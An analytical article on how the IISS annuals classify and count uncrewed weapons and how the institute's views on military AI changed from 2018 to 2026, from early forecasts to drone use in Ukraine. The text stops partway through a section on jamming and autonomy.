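# Military AI and uncrewed weapons in the IISS Military Balance and Strategic Survey

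## What the two annuals are and how they count uncrewed weapons

The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) is a London research institute founded in 1958. One of its annuals, *The Military Balance*, has appeared since 1959 and lists the armed forces, equipment and defence spending of more than 170 countries. The *Strategic Survey*, a yearly review of world politics that began in the 1960s, consists of analytical chapters and has no country lists. Officials and journalists use *The Military Balance* to find out how many tanks or frigates a state owns. Since the late 2010s they have wanted similar figures for drones and for artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons. Drones fit a list of equipment fairly well, but software fits badly because of how the institute counts.

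The first *Military Balance* was a pamphlet on the Soviet Union and NATO. Raymond Garthoff, an American specialist on Soviet affairs, later recalled that it was full of errors because its compilers had relied on published sources of very uneven quality. He also recalled that the institute published a much more accurate version in November 1960. The annual still relies on open sources. The 65th edition, *The Military Balance 2024*, covers 173 countries and territories. Its compilers asked all the governments for help, received it from many, and estimated some of the remaining figures. They took economic data mainly from the International Monetary Fund, the OECD, the World Bank and regional development banks. The editor, Robert Wall, worked with specialists in aerospace, naval forces, land warfare, defence economics and procurement; the staff list has no post for AI or software.

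Each edition comes out in February and describes the world as of the previous November. A figure may differ from the previous year's because the country's forces changed, or only because the institute reassessed old evidence. Any trend line drawn through several editions has to allow for both possibilities.

The *Strategic Survey* is interpretive, so it needs no counting rules. The publisher's page for *The Military Balance* lists the *Strategic Survey* "until 2022 only". The closest equivalent in *The Military Balance* is the editor's introduction, a short essay on what mattered most that year. In the 2018 introduction, for instance, the institute already expected states to make greater use of AI.

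### Reading a country entry

Country entries follow a standard order. They begin with figures for GDP, inflation, the defence budget and population, followed by a paragraph on the country's military capabilities and then the number of people in uniform. Next they list each service's units by role and its equipment by type. They end with paramilitary forces and deployments abroad.

In the 2024 edition, the entry for Zambia's air force has a heading for "uninhabited aerial vehicles", the institute's usual term for uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs). The only line under it reads "ISR • Medium 3+ Hermes 450", which means that Zambia has at least three Hermes 450s, an Israeli design in the 150–600 kg class, and uses them for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. The entry for neighbouring Zimbabwe's air force has no such heading.

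The printed list uses symbols to add the editors' judgements to the counts. A plus sign after a number marks a minimum, the Greek letter epsilon marks an estimate, and a dagger marks equipment whose serviceability the IISS doubts. Zambia's air force inventory, for example, has a dagger and the words "very low serviceability". But the editors reserve most of their grading for Military Balance+, the subscription database behind the book.

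Subscribers to Military Balance+ can search several years at once, look up arms contracts by country, equipment type and manufacturer, and find data on military exercises. When the 2024 edition went to press, the IISS was also adding information on armed forces' cyber capacities. For certain types of equipment, the database's analysts assign one of five levels of capability: obsolete, obsolescent, ageing, modern or advanced. For aircraft, they look at avionics, weapons, upgrades and "signature management", meaning how hard the aircraft is to detect. The grade compares a design with others in its category and does not measure a particular airframe's age or whether it can still be flown.

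### Uncrewed, automated, autonomous

An uncrewed vehicle has nobody aboard, but the term does not specify who or what decides where it goes and what it hits. The *Uncrewed Aerial Systems Primer* (2023) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the same name for vehicles that people pilot remotely and vehicles that fly semi-autonomously. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz distinguishes three kinds of system. An automatic system responds mechanically to a trigger, like an explosive on a tripwire. An automated system works through several pre-programmed steps. An autonomous system has some latitude to pursue a goal within constraints, optimising along the way. Horowitz warns that there is no broad consensus on these terms. He does not count a walking robot that opens a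 door as AI if a human operator is steering it.

The IISS defines UAVs in the 2024 notes to *The Military Balance* as "remotely piloted or controlled" aircraft and classifies them by weight and role. The book has no field for how much an aircraft does by itself. IISS researchers have covered autonomy in other publications. *Armed uninhabited aerial vehicles and the challenges of autonomy* (Barrie, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) has a chapter on autonomous weapon systems, after chapters on armed UAVs in recent wars and on development programmes.

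### The rules for drones

In practice the 2024 definitions work as a series of questions.

The first is whether the aircraft has a built-in warhead. If it does, it is listed under "loitering and direct attack munitions" instead of UAVs. This category covers air vehicles that share some features with UAVs and some with cruise missiles. A loitering munition circles in a search or holding pattern before it strikes, while a direct attack munition flies straight to its target. The definition sets no minimum weight.

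The annual next sorts aircraft without a built-in warhead by weight. Light UAVs weigh 20–150 kg, medium ones 150–600 kg and heavy ones more than 600 kg. There is no class for those under 20 kg. Bastian Giegerich, who ran the institute's defence and military analysis in 2018 and is now its director-general, explained why that year in Government Executive's *New Report Notes Erosion of Pentagon's Technological Advantage*. He said the institute had adopted a study on weight from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre and left out drones under 20 kg because "they're just too ubiquitous". He compared them with rifles and other small arms, which the annual also omits. "We would spend all our time chasing those data points," he said. He conceded that the omission was an issue, since commercially available technology in the hands of individuals can affect a military balance.

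These weight limits match a wider convention. According to the defence-data company Janes, NATO's classes are under 150 kg (Class I), 150–600 kg (Class II) and over 600 kg (Class III). Janes also notes that Britain's Military Aviation Authority subdivides Class I, with one of the dividing lines at 20 kg. The institute's "light" UAVs are therefore the heaviest part of NATO's Class I.

The 20 kg minimum still applied in the 2024 edition, but it is unclear whether it applies in the two editions since. Any new limit would appear in the explanatory notes to *The Military Balance* (2025) and IISS's *The Military Balance* (2026). The publisher's descriptions of the two books mention no change, but they would be unlikely to include that detail. Anyone comparing totals for light drones across those years should check the notes first.

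Role comes last. The definitions provide for UAVs in maritime patrol, electronic warfare, signals intelligence, reconnaissance (ISR) and "combat ISR" (CISR), which means that the aircraft can deliver weapons as well as watch. The institute assigns roles according to what each country does with its equipment, so one design can appear under different labels. Zambia's Hermes 450s are ISR aircraft. Israel flies the same type armed, according to Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones*, a list that the British organisation Drone Wars UK updated in November 2026. (MALE stands for medium-altitude, long-endurance.)

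This scheme is weakest where it separates drones from missiles. The 2024 edition's list of abbreviations does not include "one-way attack", yet a year later, at the launch of the next edition, Giegerich spoke of Ukraine "using one-way attack UAVs to strike deep inside Russia", as European Security & Defence (2025) reported. Janes classifies one-way attack platforms as missiles. According to *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, a chapter in the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), better guidance, propulsion and payloads are making these weapons steadily more like short-range missiles. Careful analysts who agree on the facts can therefore reach very different drone totals for Iran or Russia, depending on how they classify these weapons.

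For missile systems, *The Military Balance* counts launchers, not missiles, and the 2024 notes contain no separate rule on quantities for munitions that destroy themselves in use. Stocks of an attack drone can double or run out between one November and the next, whereas a total for tanks describes a fleet that lasts for years.

### Uncrewed vessels

Uncrewed maritime vehicles (UMVs) entered the country listings only in 2024, as Seapower (2024) reported. In the editor's introduction, the IISS linked the growing interest in them to Ukraine, whose cheap UMVs had damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The category covers surface and underwater craft. The IISS divides them mainly into "platforms", larger vehicles that can be counted individually, and "systems", which work in a network with other equipment and may be part of a ship's outfit. It then groups both by role: attack, maritime security, military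 data gathering, mine warfare, and utility, which covers vehicles that do several of these jobs or none of them.

Attack craft prompted the addition, but in the institute's breakdown for 2023 they accounted for only 4% of platforms and 2% of systems. Maritime security was the largest group of platforms, at 38%, and mine warfare was the largest group of systems, at 43%. The scheme is even less detailed on land, where the 2024 abbreviations include "UGV", for uninhabited ground vehicle, but the definitions describe no such class.

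### Four drones and a software update

Four familiar drones show how the rules for uncrewed aircraft work: a small camera quadcopter sold in shops, a Shahed-type attack drone (an Iranian design that Russia uses against Ukraine), the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 and the American MQ-9 Reaper.

| Drone | Deciding facts | Place under the 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | Under 20 kg | None |
| Shahed-type attack drone | Built-in warhead, at any weight | Loitering and direct attack munitions |
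| Bayraktar TB2 | Over 150 kg, reusable, carries weapons | UAVs: CISR, medium or heavy |
| MQ-9 Reaper | Over 600 kg, reusable, carries weapons | UAVs: CISR, heavy |

The count excludes quadcopters entirely, even though the IISS names them in the 2024 editor's introduction among the systems that have proved useful in recent wars. The 2024 rules do include the Shahed, and the same edition has a table of Iranian exports whose title names both UAVs and direct attack munitions.

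Drone Wars treats the TB2 and the Reaper as typical of NATO's Classes II and III, which puts both above 150 kg. The Reaper weighs several tonnes when loaded, so it is heavy by any measure. The TB2 is a borderline case because it weighs more than 600 kg fully loaded but less when empty, and the institute does not specify in its notes which weight applies. Janes, by comparison, records maximum take-off weight.

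If Turkish engineers installed software that let the TB2 pick out vehicles on the ground and attack them without an operator choosing each one, many people would regard it as a different weapon. Its entry would not change, because its weight, its CISR role and the number the country owns would all be the same. The quadcopter, with the same software, would still have no entry. A Shahed modified to circle and search might move from "direct attack" to "loitering", but both categories are listed under the same heading.

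Under the IISS definitions, arming an ISR aircraft makes it a CISR aircraft. France, for example, flew its Reapers unarmed from 2014 and began to arm them in late 2019, according to Drone Wars. Adding software that chooses a missile's target does not change the aircraft's listing.

Military Balance+ might do better, since its analysts consider avionics and upgrades when they grade an aircraft. However, the institute's published criteria do not include autonomy, and the analysts would first have to learn of the update, which is hard even for people who study a single war closely. *UAVs* (2026), an IISS strategic dossier separate from both annuals, mentions claims that one Ukrainian drone can identify and engage targets autonomously, but adds that confirmed technical details remain limited. It also finds that technical updates in Ukraine often follow one another within days, too quickly for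 a yearly book to keep up.

### Why count at all

Horowitz gave the general reason for the difficulty in 2018, when he argued that AI is an enabling technology with uses across many kinds of equipment, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile, a submarine or a tank. He described three uses. AI can direct a physical object, such as a drone, without human supervision. It can process information, as in Project Maven, the American programme to automate the analysis of drone video. It can also support command by sifting large amounts of data and making forecasts that people or other algorithms act on. Only the first use puts software inside something that *The Military Balance* is likely to list, and even then the annual lists the drone rather than its software.

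His second point, which applies beyond AI, was that armed forces gain or lose from a technology mostly through how they organise themselves to use it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but the Royal Navy saw it mainly as a source of spotter planes for its battleships, while the Japanese and American navies turned carriers into mobile airfields. An inventory from those years could have listed every carrier correctly without showing this important difference in how navies used them.

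Horowitz argued from the nature of the technology and from history. He thought no military had yet used AI in a way that amounted to a military innovation, so he had little combat evidence to draw on. Counting weapons is still useful under his argument, because a targeting program needs aircraft and munitions, and a state with 10 armed drones cannot do what a state with 1,000 can, whatever software they run.

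Giegerich had reached a similar view about cyber forces in his Government Executive interview. He said one can compare budgets or assigned personnel without necessarily learning what a country can do. The IISS took up the problem in the 2024 editor's introduction. It said a focus on forces and equipment "remains a key element of assessing state power", with China as its example. It then described AI, cyber and defence-industrial capacity as "increasingly important qualitative factors shaping conflict" and said it was expanding its research to capture them, but it did not promise a new line in the country entries.

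The best argument for the old method is that its results are comparable. The editors put every country into one format, translate national names for units into a common vocabulary, and apply the same definitions throughout. Readers can follow the series back to 1959. The counts also provide a baseline for measuring wartime losses, and nobody has a similar baseline for military software. Because the institute already had a figure for Russia's active tanks in early 2022, it could report two years later that Russia had lost about that many, over 2,900, and estimate from the stored vehicles that Russia could sustain heavy losses for roughly three more years.

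Drone Wars publishes a narrower count that can be more useful for some questions. It covers only states that operate armed drones in NATO's Classes II and III, and its November 2026 list has 54 of them. The group works from press reports, satellite images and official statements, and it explains its doubts about individual cases, such as whether Turkish forces are flying the drones in Somalia and whether Kazakhstan bought its Chinese ones for prestige. It also records how the drones are used. The entry for Nigeria includes a strike in December 2023 that killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival, and *The Military Balance* has no heading for such events. The IISS, however, includes unarmed drones and attack munitions, which Drone Wars leaves out, and lists them alongside the rest of a country's military equipment. Neither list includes small quadcopters or has a column for autonomy.

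## From 2017 to 2021: AI as a future advantage, armed drones as a present one

The table of contents of the 2018 *Military Balance* lists an essay on AI in the opening chapter and "Armed unmanned aerial vehicles: production and procurement" in the next, *Comparative defence statistics* (2018). The split made sense at the time because governments were already buying armed drones and using them in war, so an analyst could list the producers and buyers. For AI, the institute had to reason about what states would probably do.

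### The argument about AI in 2018

The 2018 editor's introduction opens under the heading "Western technology edge erodes further". China and Russia were developing faster and more precise weapons, and militarily useful technology was getting cheaper for everyone. The institute expected Western governments to look for "leap-ahead" technologies that would restore their lead, and thought they would have to accept more risk in development.

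The institute argued that states would turn to AI and machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) to automate decisions, because some modern sensors already gathered information faster than people could process it. States would hope to improve their weapons and gain an early advantage. As one side sped up, the other would have less time to respond and might automate its own defences so that a first strike could not cripple it. With less time to check a warning, either side could more easily misjudge what was happening. Other countries would then want the same technology. The institute worried most about strategic weapons, where stability depends on each side knowing something about what the other is doing.

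As a remedy, it called for "more measured and smarter diplomacy", closer ties between armed forces, and confidence- and security-building measures, such as advance notice of exercises, which reduce the fear of surprise attack. It also called on states to make greater use of their alliances. It did not describe a confidence-building measure for AI, and one would be hard to design. Inspectors can count launchers or watch an exercise, but they would learn little from such a visit about how a program ranks targets.

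The reasoning is plausible, but it is a forecast, and the institute cited no accident, exercise or war game to support it. Automation could also have the opposite effect if software that sorts sensor data in seconds leaves commanders more time to think. The institute in effect assumed that states would use the time saved to act sooner.

It said that even with AI, the nature of war fighting would still be recognisable to the institute's founders, who had lived through the Second World War.

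According to the published opening of the essay, "Big data, artificial intelligence and defence", big-data analysis, machine learning and AI lie on a continuum that will "progressively remove human beings from complex decision-making". This is a bolder claim than the one in the introduction, which referred to augmenting human capacities. The essay was more modest about the software of the day, which could pick out similar targets or predict correlated behaviour, but mostly did so by running algorithms over very large data sets, without "genuine cognition".

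### China as innovator and exporter

The institute also judged that China was moving from "catching up" with the West to becoming a global defence innovator, and that in some areas it had already done so. *China and Russia are catching up with military power of US and West* (Sengupta, 2018) reported that John Chipman, then the institute's director-general, warned at the launch that leap-ahead technologies were "no guarantee of success" for Western governments and that China "might be the one to leap ahead". But China would also have to improve its training, doctrine and tactics. In The National's *Western military losing its edge to new challenges*, Chipman blamed part of the West's difficulty on the "growing democratisation of technology".

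The evidence for China's rise was mainly hardware. The institute expected China to have a front-line unit of J-20 stealth fighters before 2020 and thought a new air-to-air missile, the PL-15, could enter service in 2018. Douglas Barrie, the institute's military aerospace analyst, told Government Executive that a jet in a 9G turn had a reasonable chance of surviving the existing generation of missiles, but that a weapon like the PL-15 would be much harder to escape. The introduction also mentioned Chinese work on high-performance computing and quantum communications but gave no Chinese example of military AI.

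Readers can check forecasts about aircraft against events such as China forming its first operational J-20 unit, which had happened by the end of 2019, according to an unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare. The introduction's forecast about AI named no country or date, so nobody could test it in the same way.

The institute had firmer evidence on armed drones. In 2018 it counted nine countries to which China had exported them. Government Executive named Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan and Nigeria among the buyers and noted that the United States had declined to share the technology with those four. James Hackett, who edited the annual, warned that Western troops could no longer assume that low-risk deployments would stay low-risk.

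Barrie and colleagues later explained how China had found these customers. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement to limit the spread of missiles and drones. Its strictest category covers vehicles that can carry 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members start with a presumption against exporting them. Washington put the Predator, its first armed drone of the Afghan war, in that category and turned down the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which had asked about it in 2004 and 2009. Both turned to China, which is outside the regime. China's success therefore owed a good deal to American export policy, and sales figures alone are weak evidence of whose drones were better.

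In late 2021 Barrie and colleagues listed 12 countries operating Chinese armed drones, not counting Jordan, which had bought some and withdrawn them. The rise from nine to 12 is only approximate, because the earlier figure is for countries that received exports and the later one is for operators. Their list also omits Zambia, although they name it shortly afterwards as a user of the Chinese CH-3. The 2024 *Military Balance* lists no CH-3 for Zambia, so the institute's publications sometimes disagree about which countries own drones, even large ones.

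### The editions of 2019 and 2020

The IISS flyer for the 2019 edition advertised essays on nuclear arms control, quantum computing and 60 years of defence analysis, along with a wall chart of China's armed forces. It did not mention AI. In the interview *IISS' Hackett on 2019 Military Balance, Global Trends*, Hackett said that China's military modernisation was again "front and center" and talked about new equipment and shipbuilding. For 2020 the IISS advertised texts on the technology behind China's modernisation, military use of the electromagnetic spectrum, and space. A flyer lists only highlights, and the country chapters may well have discussed AI. Still, the choice of topics suggests that the institute saw AI as one emerging technology among several and often approached technology through China.

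Even less evidence is available for the *Strategic Survey*. The bookseller World of Books describes *The Strategic Survey 2018* as an analysis of the year's key events in international relations and mentions no particular technology, but the description is too short to show much about what the chapters cover.

The Weapons and Warfare article covers the Chinese debate of 2019 in some detail, but it credits no source, so its judgements cannot be attributed to the IISS. It explains the term "intelligentisation", which China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), use for adding advanced automation, big data and AI to military systems. At a forum in late 2019, researchers from China's Academy of Military Sciences said that operations would involve closer work between people and machines and, eventually, autonomous attack. They wanted to shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding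 and acting, the same race for time that worried the IISS in 2018.

But the researchers also said that AI "cannot completely replace people". According to the article, Chinese discussions still seemed to assume a human in the loop because decision-making in the PLA was so centralised, and Xi Jinping had centralised it further. If that is right, the 2018 argument left out the possibility that a government wants faster decisions but refuses to let machines make them because it dislikes delegating to anyone. In the article's assessment, the early benefits of AI were likely to come more in logistics and command support than in weapons.

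### Armed drones in four wars

In December 2021 the institute published its separate report on armed drones and autonomy, which grew out of a seminar that June. By then at least 20 countries had armed drones. Barrie and colleagues looked at how the drones had performed in four wars.

The war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020 came closest to the popular idea of a war won by drones. Azerbaijan had Turkish TB2s and several types of loitering munition, and it began by attacking Armenia's air defences. It used old An-2 aeroplanes as decoys. The crew took off and parachuted out, and the empty aircraft flew on to expose the positions of Armenian radars. Within two weeks Armenia had reportedly lost 60 surface-to-air missile systems. Azerbaijan then used its drones against artillery, armour and supply lines.

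But Azerbaijan had other advantages. Its forces had exercised with Turkey's for a decade and had included drones in the campaign plan from the start. Armenia had no armed UAVs and had barely coordinated its air defences. Bad weather meant that drones played little part in the battle for Shusha, which Armenia lost two days before the ceasefire.

In eastern Ukraine after 2014, unarmed drones mattered more than armed ones. Russian-backed separatists and Russian "volunteers" used them to find targets for artillery, and Ukrainian troops frequently came under fire within 15 minutes of being spotted. One model was the DJI Phantom, a shop-bought quadcopter too light for *The Military Balance* to count.

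In Libya the advantage shifted from the Libyan National Army to the government in Tripoli. Chinese-made Wing Loong drones, apparently flown by the United Arab Emirates, supported the army's advance on Tripoli in 2019. The United Nations attributed more than 800 drone attacks to that side up to 2019 and 280 to the government. Turkey then gave the government more TB2s, but Barrie and colleagues attach greater importance to the air defences that Turkey set up around the city, which protected the drones' ground control stations. The siege ended in June 2020.

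Turkey also sent TB2s and larger Anka-S drones against Syrian forces in early 2020, after air strikes killed 34 of its soldiers. The Turkish military claimed it had destroyed 151 tanks and eight air-defence systems before its ground operations began. The drones became somewhat less effective once Syrian and Russian forces adjusted their air defences and jamming.

Barrie and colleagues conclude that armed drones were clearly useful but that some claims about them as war-winning weapons were "overblown". Their cases support this, since drones did best against opponents with weak or badly organised air defences. The US Air Force, which had almost 300 Reapers, was already looking for a successor that could survive against stronger defences. An equipment list from early 2020 could have shown that Azerbaijan had a much larger drone fleet, but not how poorly Armenia's missile batteries worked together.

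In 2018 the institute placed Russia beside China as a challenger to Western technology. But this report describes Russia as almost 20 years behind the United States in armed drones and only beginning to bring its first into service.

### What held autonomy back

Barrie and colleagues explain the outcomes of the four wars without reference to AI. Turkish officials called their massed drones in Syria "swarms", meaning only that they had sent many at once. The report discusses machine learning mainly in its third chapter, and much of that discussion is about why armed forces were not yet using it to run drones.

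Some of the reasons were physical. Software that combines data from several sensors uses a lot of power, and a drone needs that software most where an enemy is jamming satellite navigation. The power demand mattered mainly for small battery-powered drones, since a TB2 burns fuel and can fly for 27 hours. Communication was also difficult, because encryption can delay control signals and the radio links hardest for an enemy to detect could carry only small amounts of data.

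Barrie and colleagues give more weight to trust. Machine learning finds correlations but cannot infer causes, so an operator may get no usable explanation of why a program has chosen a target. An enemy might have tampered with the training data. Developers also trained much of this software in simulations, and they would learn how well these matched a real battlefield only when the weapon was used on one. A weapon that chooses its own targets also fails a rule of thumb that Barrie and colleagues quote from another analyst: successful uses of AI either keep a person somewhere in the loop or involve tasks where failure does very little harm.

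The technical account is imprecise in places. It treats unsupervised learning, in which software looks for patterns in unlabelled data, as part of deep learning, but deep learning is a family of methods that can use labelled or unlabelled data. The argument about trust does not depend on this classification.

A swarm, in the technical sense, is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. A human can direct a swarm fairly easily if one drone leads it, but an enemy can then disable the rest by destroying the leader. Having the drones decide collectively instead means the group can survive losses, but it gives the operator less control. China demonstrated 119 fixed-wing drones flying in formation in 2017, and the company EHang showed 1,180 drones coordinating their flight in 2020, but neither display required the drones to find a target while an opponent tried to stop them.

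Evidence about individual Chinese weapons was weaker still. Barrie and colleagues repeat a designer's claim that the GJ-2 drone can identify enemies and analyse threats by itself. They name the designer as Ziyan UAV, but in the previous chapter they attribute the GJ family to Chengdu, so it is unclear which aircraft the claim describes.

In 2018 the institute expected competition to push states towards automation, but in 2021 Barrie and colleagues expected distrust of the software to make operators hesitate. Both could be right if armed forces are cautious in peacetime and much less so when they are losing, though none of the four wars tested this.

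### Law and the definition of an autonomous weapon

The December 2021 report raises legal and ethical concerns even about drones that people control remotely, because governments may resort to force more readily when the operator is far from danger. Letting a machine decide to kill is a further step, and lawyers were unsure how increasingly automated weapons would fit within the law of armed conflict.

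Such concerns, along with industrial rivalry and differing military priorities, had already influenced what some European states bought. Britain had used armed Reapers since 2008, but Germany was still divided over whether to have armed drones.

Barrie and colleagues define a lethal autonomous weapon system strictly. Once deployed, it must carry out its mission in a complex environment without human help, find and categorise legitimate targets, and be able to call off an attack if, for example, the harm to civilians would be out of proportion to the military gain. A weapon that met this definition could perhaps comply with the law, but such weapons were a long way off in 2021. The definition excludes a cruder machine that attacks anything resembling a tank and cannot detect a bus beside it, even though such a machine would be easier to build and more dangerous to civilians.

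## From 2022 to 2026: Ukraine, mass production and AI in use

The 2022 edition of *The Military Balance* described the world as of November 2021, three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The *Strategic Survey* for 2022 and the 2023 edition of *The Military Balance* set out the institute's early lessons from the war, most of them about ammunition, training and the difficulty of hiding troops. They treated drones as one weapon among many.

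### The *Strategic Survey* of 2022

In *Russia's War in Ukraine* (2023), the chapter on military lessons in *Strategic Survey 2022*, the IISS called competence the "prime military capability" and argued that numbers still mattered, both on the battlefield and in stockpiles. High costs and long manufacturing times limited many precision weapons, while satellites and UAVs were making forces harder to hide. The institute's summary of the chapter does not mention AI. The volume also had essays on competition in outer space and China's military modernisation.

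*The Strategic Survey 2022* seems to have been the last in the series. A Dutch bookseller lists a *Strategic Survey 2023* with essays on the "deepening US-China rivalry", but the ISBN belongs to another IISS annual, *The Armed Conflict Survey 2023*. The listing also says the book explains what will shape the international agenda in 2023, as the publisher said of the 2022 edition. Routledge, the publisher, still included the *Strategic Survey* in its list of IISS publications in 2023, but by 2025 its note on the IISS had replaced it with *The Armed Conflict Survey*. If the series did end with the 2022 edition, it ended just as the war in Ukraine was beginning to produce evidence about military AI, and the institute's later judgements on AI and on US-Chinese technology competition have to come from elsewhere.

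### Misjudging Russia

The essay on early lessons in *Military Balance 2023* acknowledges that many outside observers had misjudged Russia's military power. Russia's exercises, including the snap drills meant to test readiness, were more heavily scripted than they appeared, and corruption may have reduced the return on more than a decade of modernisation spending. Observers also underestimated Ukraine's new corps of non-commissioned officers and its will to fight.

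The institute called for "more regular and more qualitative assessments of military capability". It added that such work is hard when analysts cannot get access to an army, and harder when the army's own reports have misled its commanders. An analyst who cannot judge a brigade's training from outside has even less chance of judging its targeting software.

The 2023 essay mostly described how drones were being used. Russia had failed to win control of the air, so it relied on weapons fired from a distance, and late in 2022 it added UAVs and direct-attack munitions from Iran. Ukraine combined information from small UAVs to improve its artillery fire, much as Russian-backed separatists had done with quadcopters after 2014. The institute warned that a force relying only on precision weapons would be expensive and hard to resupply, and that governments might have to strike a balance "between mass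 and capability".

### Artillery and drones in 2024 and 2025

In the 2024 editor's introduction, the IISS applied that advice to particular weapons, saying that armed forces needed to maintain traditional capacities, such as artillery, while adopting newer technologies, such as uninhabited systems and high-speed weapons. It said the rate at which Ukraine and Russia fired ammunition had shown Western governments how far their production had declined after years of planning for "just-in-time rather than just-in-case". In a press release carried by Seapower, the institute said some armed forces were reviving their neglected artillery and air defences while also buying direct-attack munitions.

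The institute now saw a use for a far greater range of drones. It named direct-attack munitions and quadcopters alongside the medium- and high-altitude aircraft that had long been standard, and added uncrewed maritime vehicles to the country lists. Demand had led to a wave of export deals, with Turkey and Iran supplying "various actors". The institute's main example of a new exporter in 2018 had been China.

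A year later, in launch remarks that European Security & Defence reported, Giegerich said Ukraine's "inadequate combat mass" had driven it to focus on fast innovation cycles and a growing range of UAVs. In other words, Ukraine built drones because it was short of troops and heavy weapons. Greg Torode's Reuters report on the 2025 edition supports the point about troops. It quotes the institute's finding that Ukraine had "suffered a serious drain on its personnel", whereas Russia could keep its units manned.

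But shortage cannot fully explain the innovation, because Russia had more of nearly everything and innovated too. *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine*, a chapter of the IISS's March 2026 dossier on UAVs, gives causes that apply to both countries: cheap drones and parts were available on the world market, both states were fairly good at buying and making them, and a front line that hardly moved led both to look for a new advantage.

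AI received little attention in coverage of the 2025 edition. Army Recognition's *Global defense spending reaches a new peak as Military Balance 2025 highlights* mentions it, along with automation and additive manufacturing (3D printing), as a way for arms makers to speed up production. It is unclear whether this point comes from the IISS or from Army Recognition.

### The tank forecast of February 2025

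Russia lost about 1,400 main battle tanks in 2024, bringing its losses since the invasion to more than 4,000. At the 2025 launch, Giegerich also said that if Russia kept fighting at the 2024 pace and losing as many tanks, it would have too few for "effective offensive operations" after early 2026. Breaking Defense's *Russia overtakes all of Europe on defense spending in key metric* (2025) quoted the same statement. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia can keep fighting for another year despite heavy losses* (2025) used the more pessimistic half of the judgement as its headline.

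According to Diakonov (2025), in *Russia replenished tanks lost in 2024, but future issues loom, ISW says*, the IISS estimated that Russia had replaced the tanks it lost in 2024. It had built or refurbished more than 1,500 tanks, along with 2,800 other armoured vehicles, enough to replace about three-quarters of its losses of those other vehicles. Refurbishment was using up the old vehicles in storage, and Giegerich did not think that production and refurbishment could offset the losses indefinitely. The institute's panel said it was unclear how far Russia would make up the difference by building more new tanks or importing them.

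The institute also changed its estimate. In early 2024 it estimated that the army could go on absorbing losses for about three more years, until early 2027. A year later it estimated that the army could attack effectively only until early 2026. The second estimate was for a more demanding task, since an army can keep absorbing losses after it has become too weak to attack effectively.

When the 2026 edition came out, the institute wrote that Russia "has been able to adapt, regenerate and maintain its capability" (Heuclin, 2026, *Europe faces large 'shortfalls' in its defence*). The institute could not easily imagine the war ending soon. It was therefore wrong to read the forecast as a date for the end of Russia's attacks.

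The forecast itself is harder to assess, because it applied only if Russia kept fighting as it had in 2024, and Russia changed its methods. The dossier describes Russian forces replacing concentrations of armour with small infantry attacks and motorcycle raids. An army that attacks in this way needs fewer tanks and probably loses fewer. The word "effective" is also open to interpretation. In 2025 Russia took no more than 1% of Ukraine's territory, with casualties that often exceeded 1,000 a day, according to Defence24's *Global military balance in 2026*. A general finding that Russia has regenerated is not enough to assess the forecast without Russia's tank losses for 2025 and the number of usable tanks left in storage.

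The institute had good reason to attach its conditions. An inventory can be used to estimate how long a stock will last at a given rate of use, but not to predict when an army will find a way to use less.

### The 2026 edition

In 2018 the institute could only warn of what automated decisions might do, but by 2026 it was writing about AI as already in use. In a passage that Heuclin quotes, it said the war had driven "rapid and continuous evolution in technologies", notably in uninhabited systems and AI, as well as in tactics and the speed of arms production.

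Defence24's examples from the edition are nearly all about drones. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine launched drones from trucks inside Russia and destroyed aircraft of Russia's bomber force, Long-Range Aviation. Russia took a leading role in drones guided through a fibre-optic cable, which unspools behind the aircraft and leaves no radio signal to jam. It also set up dedicated Unmanned Systems Forces and struck Ukrainian drone production sites more often. Ukraine partly offset these efforts with interceptor UAVs, which attack other drones in the air. The IISS advertised its podcast on the edition with the phrase "institutionalised drone warfare".

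AI may have played some part in any of these, but nothing Defence24 describes required it. Launching drones from a truck takes smuggling and planning. A fibre-optic cable even reduces the need for AI, because the operator keeps control all the way to the target. At least in the published summaries, the 2026 judgement on AI is therefore much less well supported than the judgement on drones.

The institute considered Spiderweb alongside the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, in which B-2 stealth bombers attacked nuclear sites. Cheap drones and some of the most expensive aircraft in the world had both served their purpose within a few weeks of each other. The institute presented this as a growing dilemma for military planners, who must divide their money between advanced weapons that take years to develop and weapons that factories can make quickly, cheaply and in large numbers. Drones were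 now an example of the mass-produced weapons, whereas the 2024 edition had treated them as the new technology that governments had to balance against artillery.

Heuclin reports that the IISS pointed to the drone incursions into Poland in September 2025 and judged European forces "ill-prepared" for attacks on the scale that Ukraine faces. The contents list of *The Military Balance 2026* has two thematic essays, "Fortifying NATO's eastern flank" and "Global defence spending". Neither is about AI, which had its own essay in the 2018 edition. AI could still come up in the regional chapters, which have sections on arms procurement and industry.

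In this edition, the institute judged that Europe remains critically dependent on the United States for cloud computing, intelligence and space-based assets, and that in several areas of intelligence and early warning this dependence is likely to last well beyond 2030. Armed forces need such computing capacity to run AI on large amounts of battlefield data.

On China, Defence24's summary is about hardware. China completed its third aircraft carrier in 2025 and publicly displayed its air-launched nuclear missile, and Pakistan used Chinese aircraft and missiles to shoot down at least one Indian Rafale fighter. The shootdown adds combat evidence to the institute's case for China's rise, which in 2018 was based on weapons that had not yet been used in combat. The summary gives no similar evidence about Chinese military AI.

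### Jamming and autonomy

The dossier is much more specific than the annual about what software does in Ukraine. UAVs have become the largest single cause of casualties there, and both armies jam them, so the IISS describes Ukraine as arguably the most contested electromagnetic environment in the world. A drone usually needs a satellite signal for positioning and a radio link to its operator, and it may lose both near the front.

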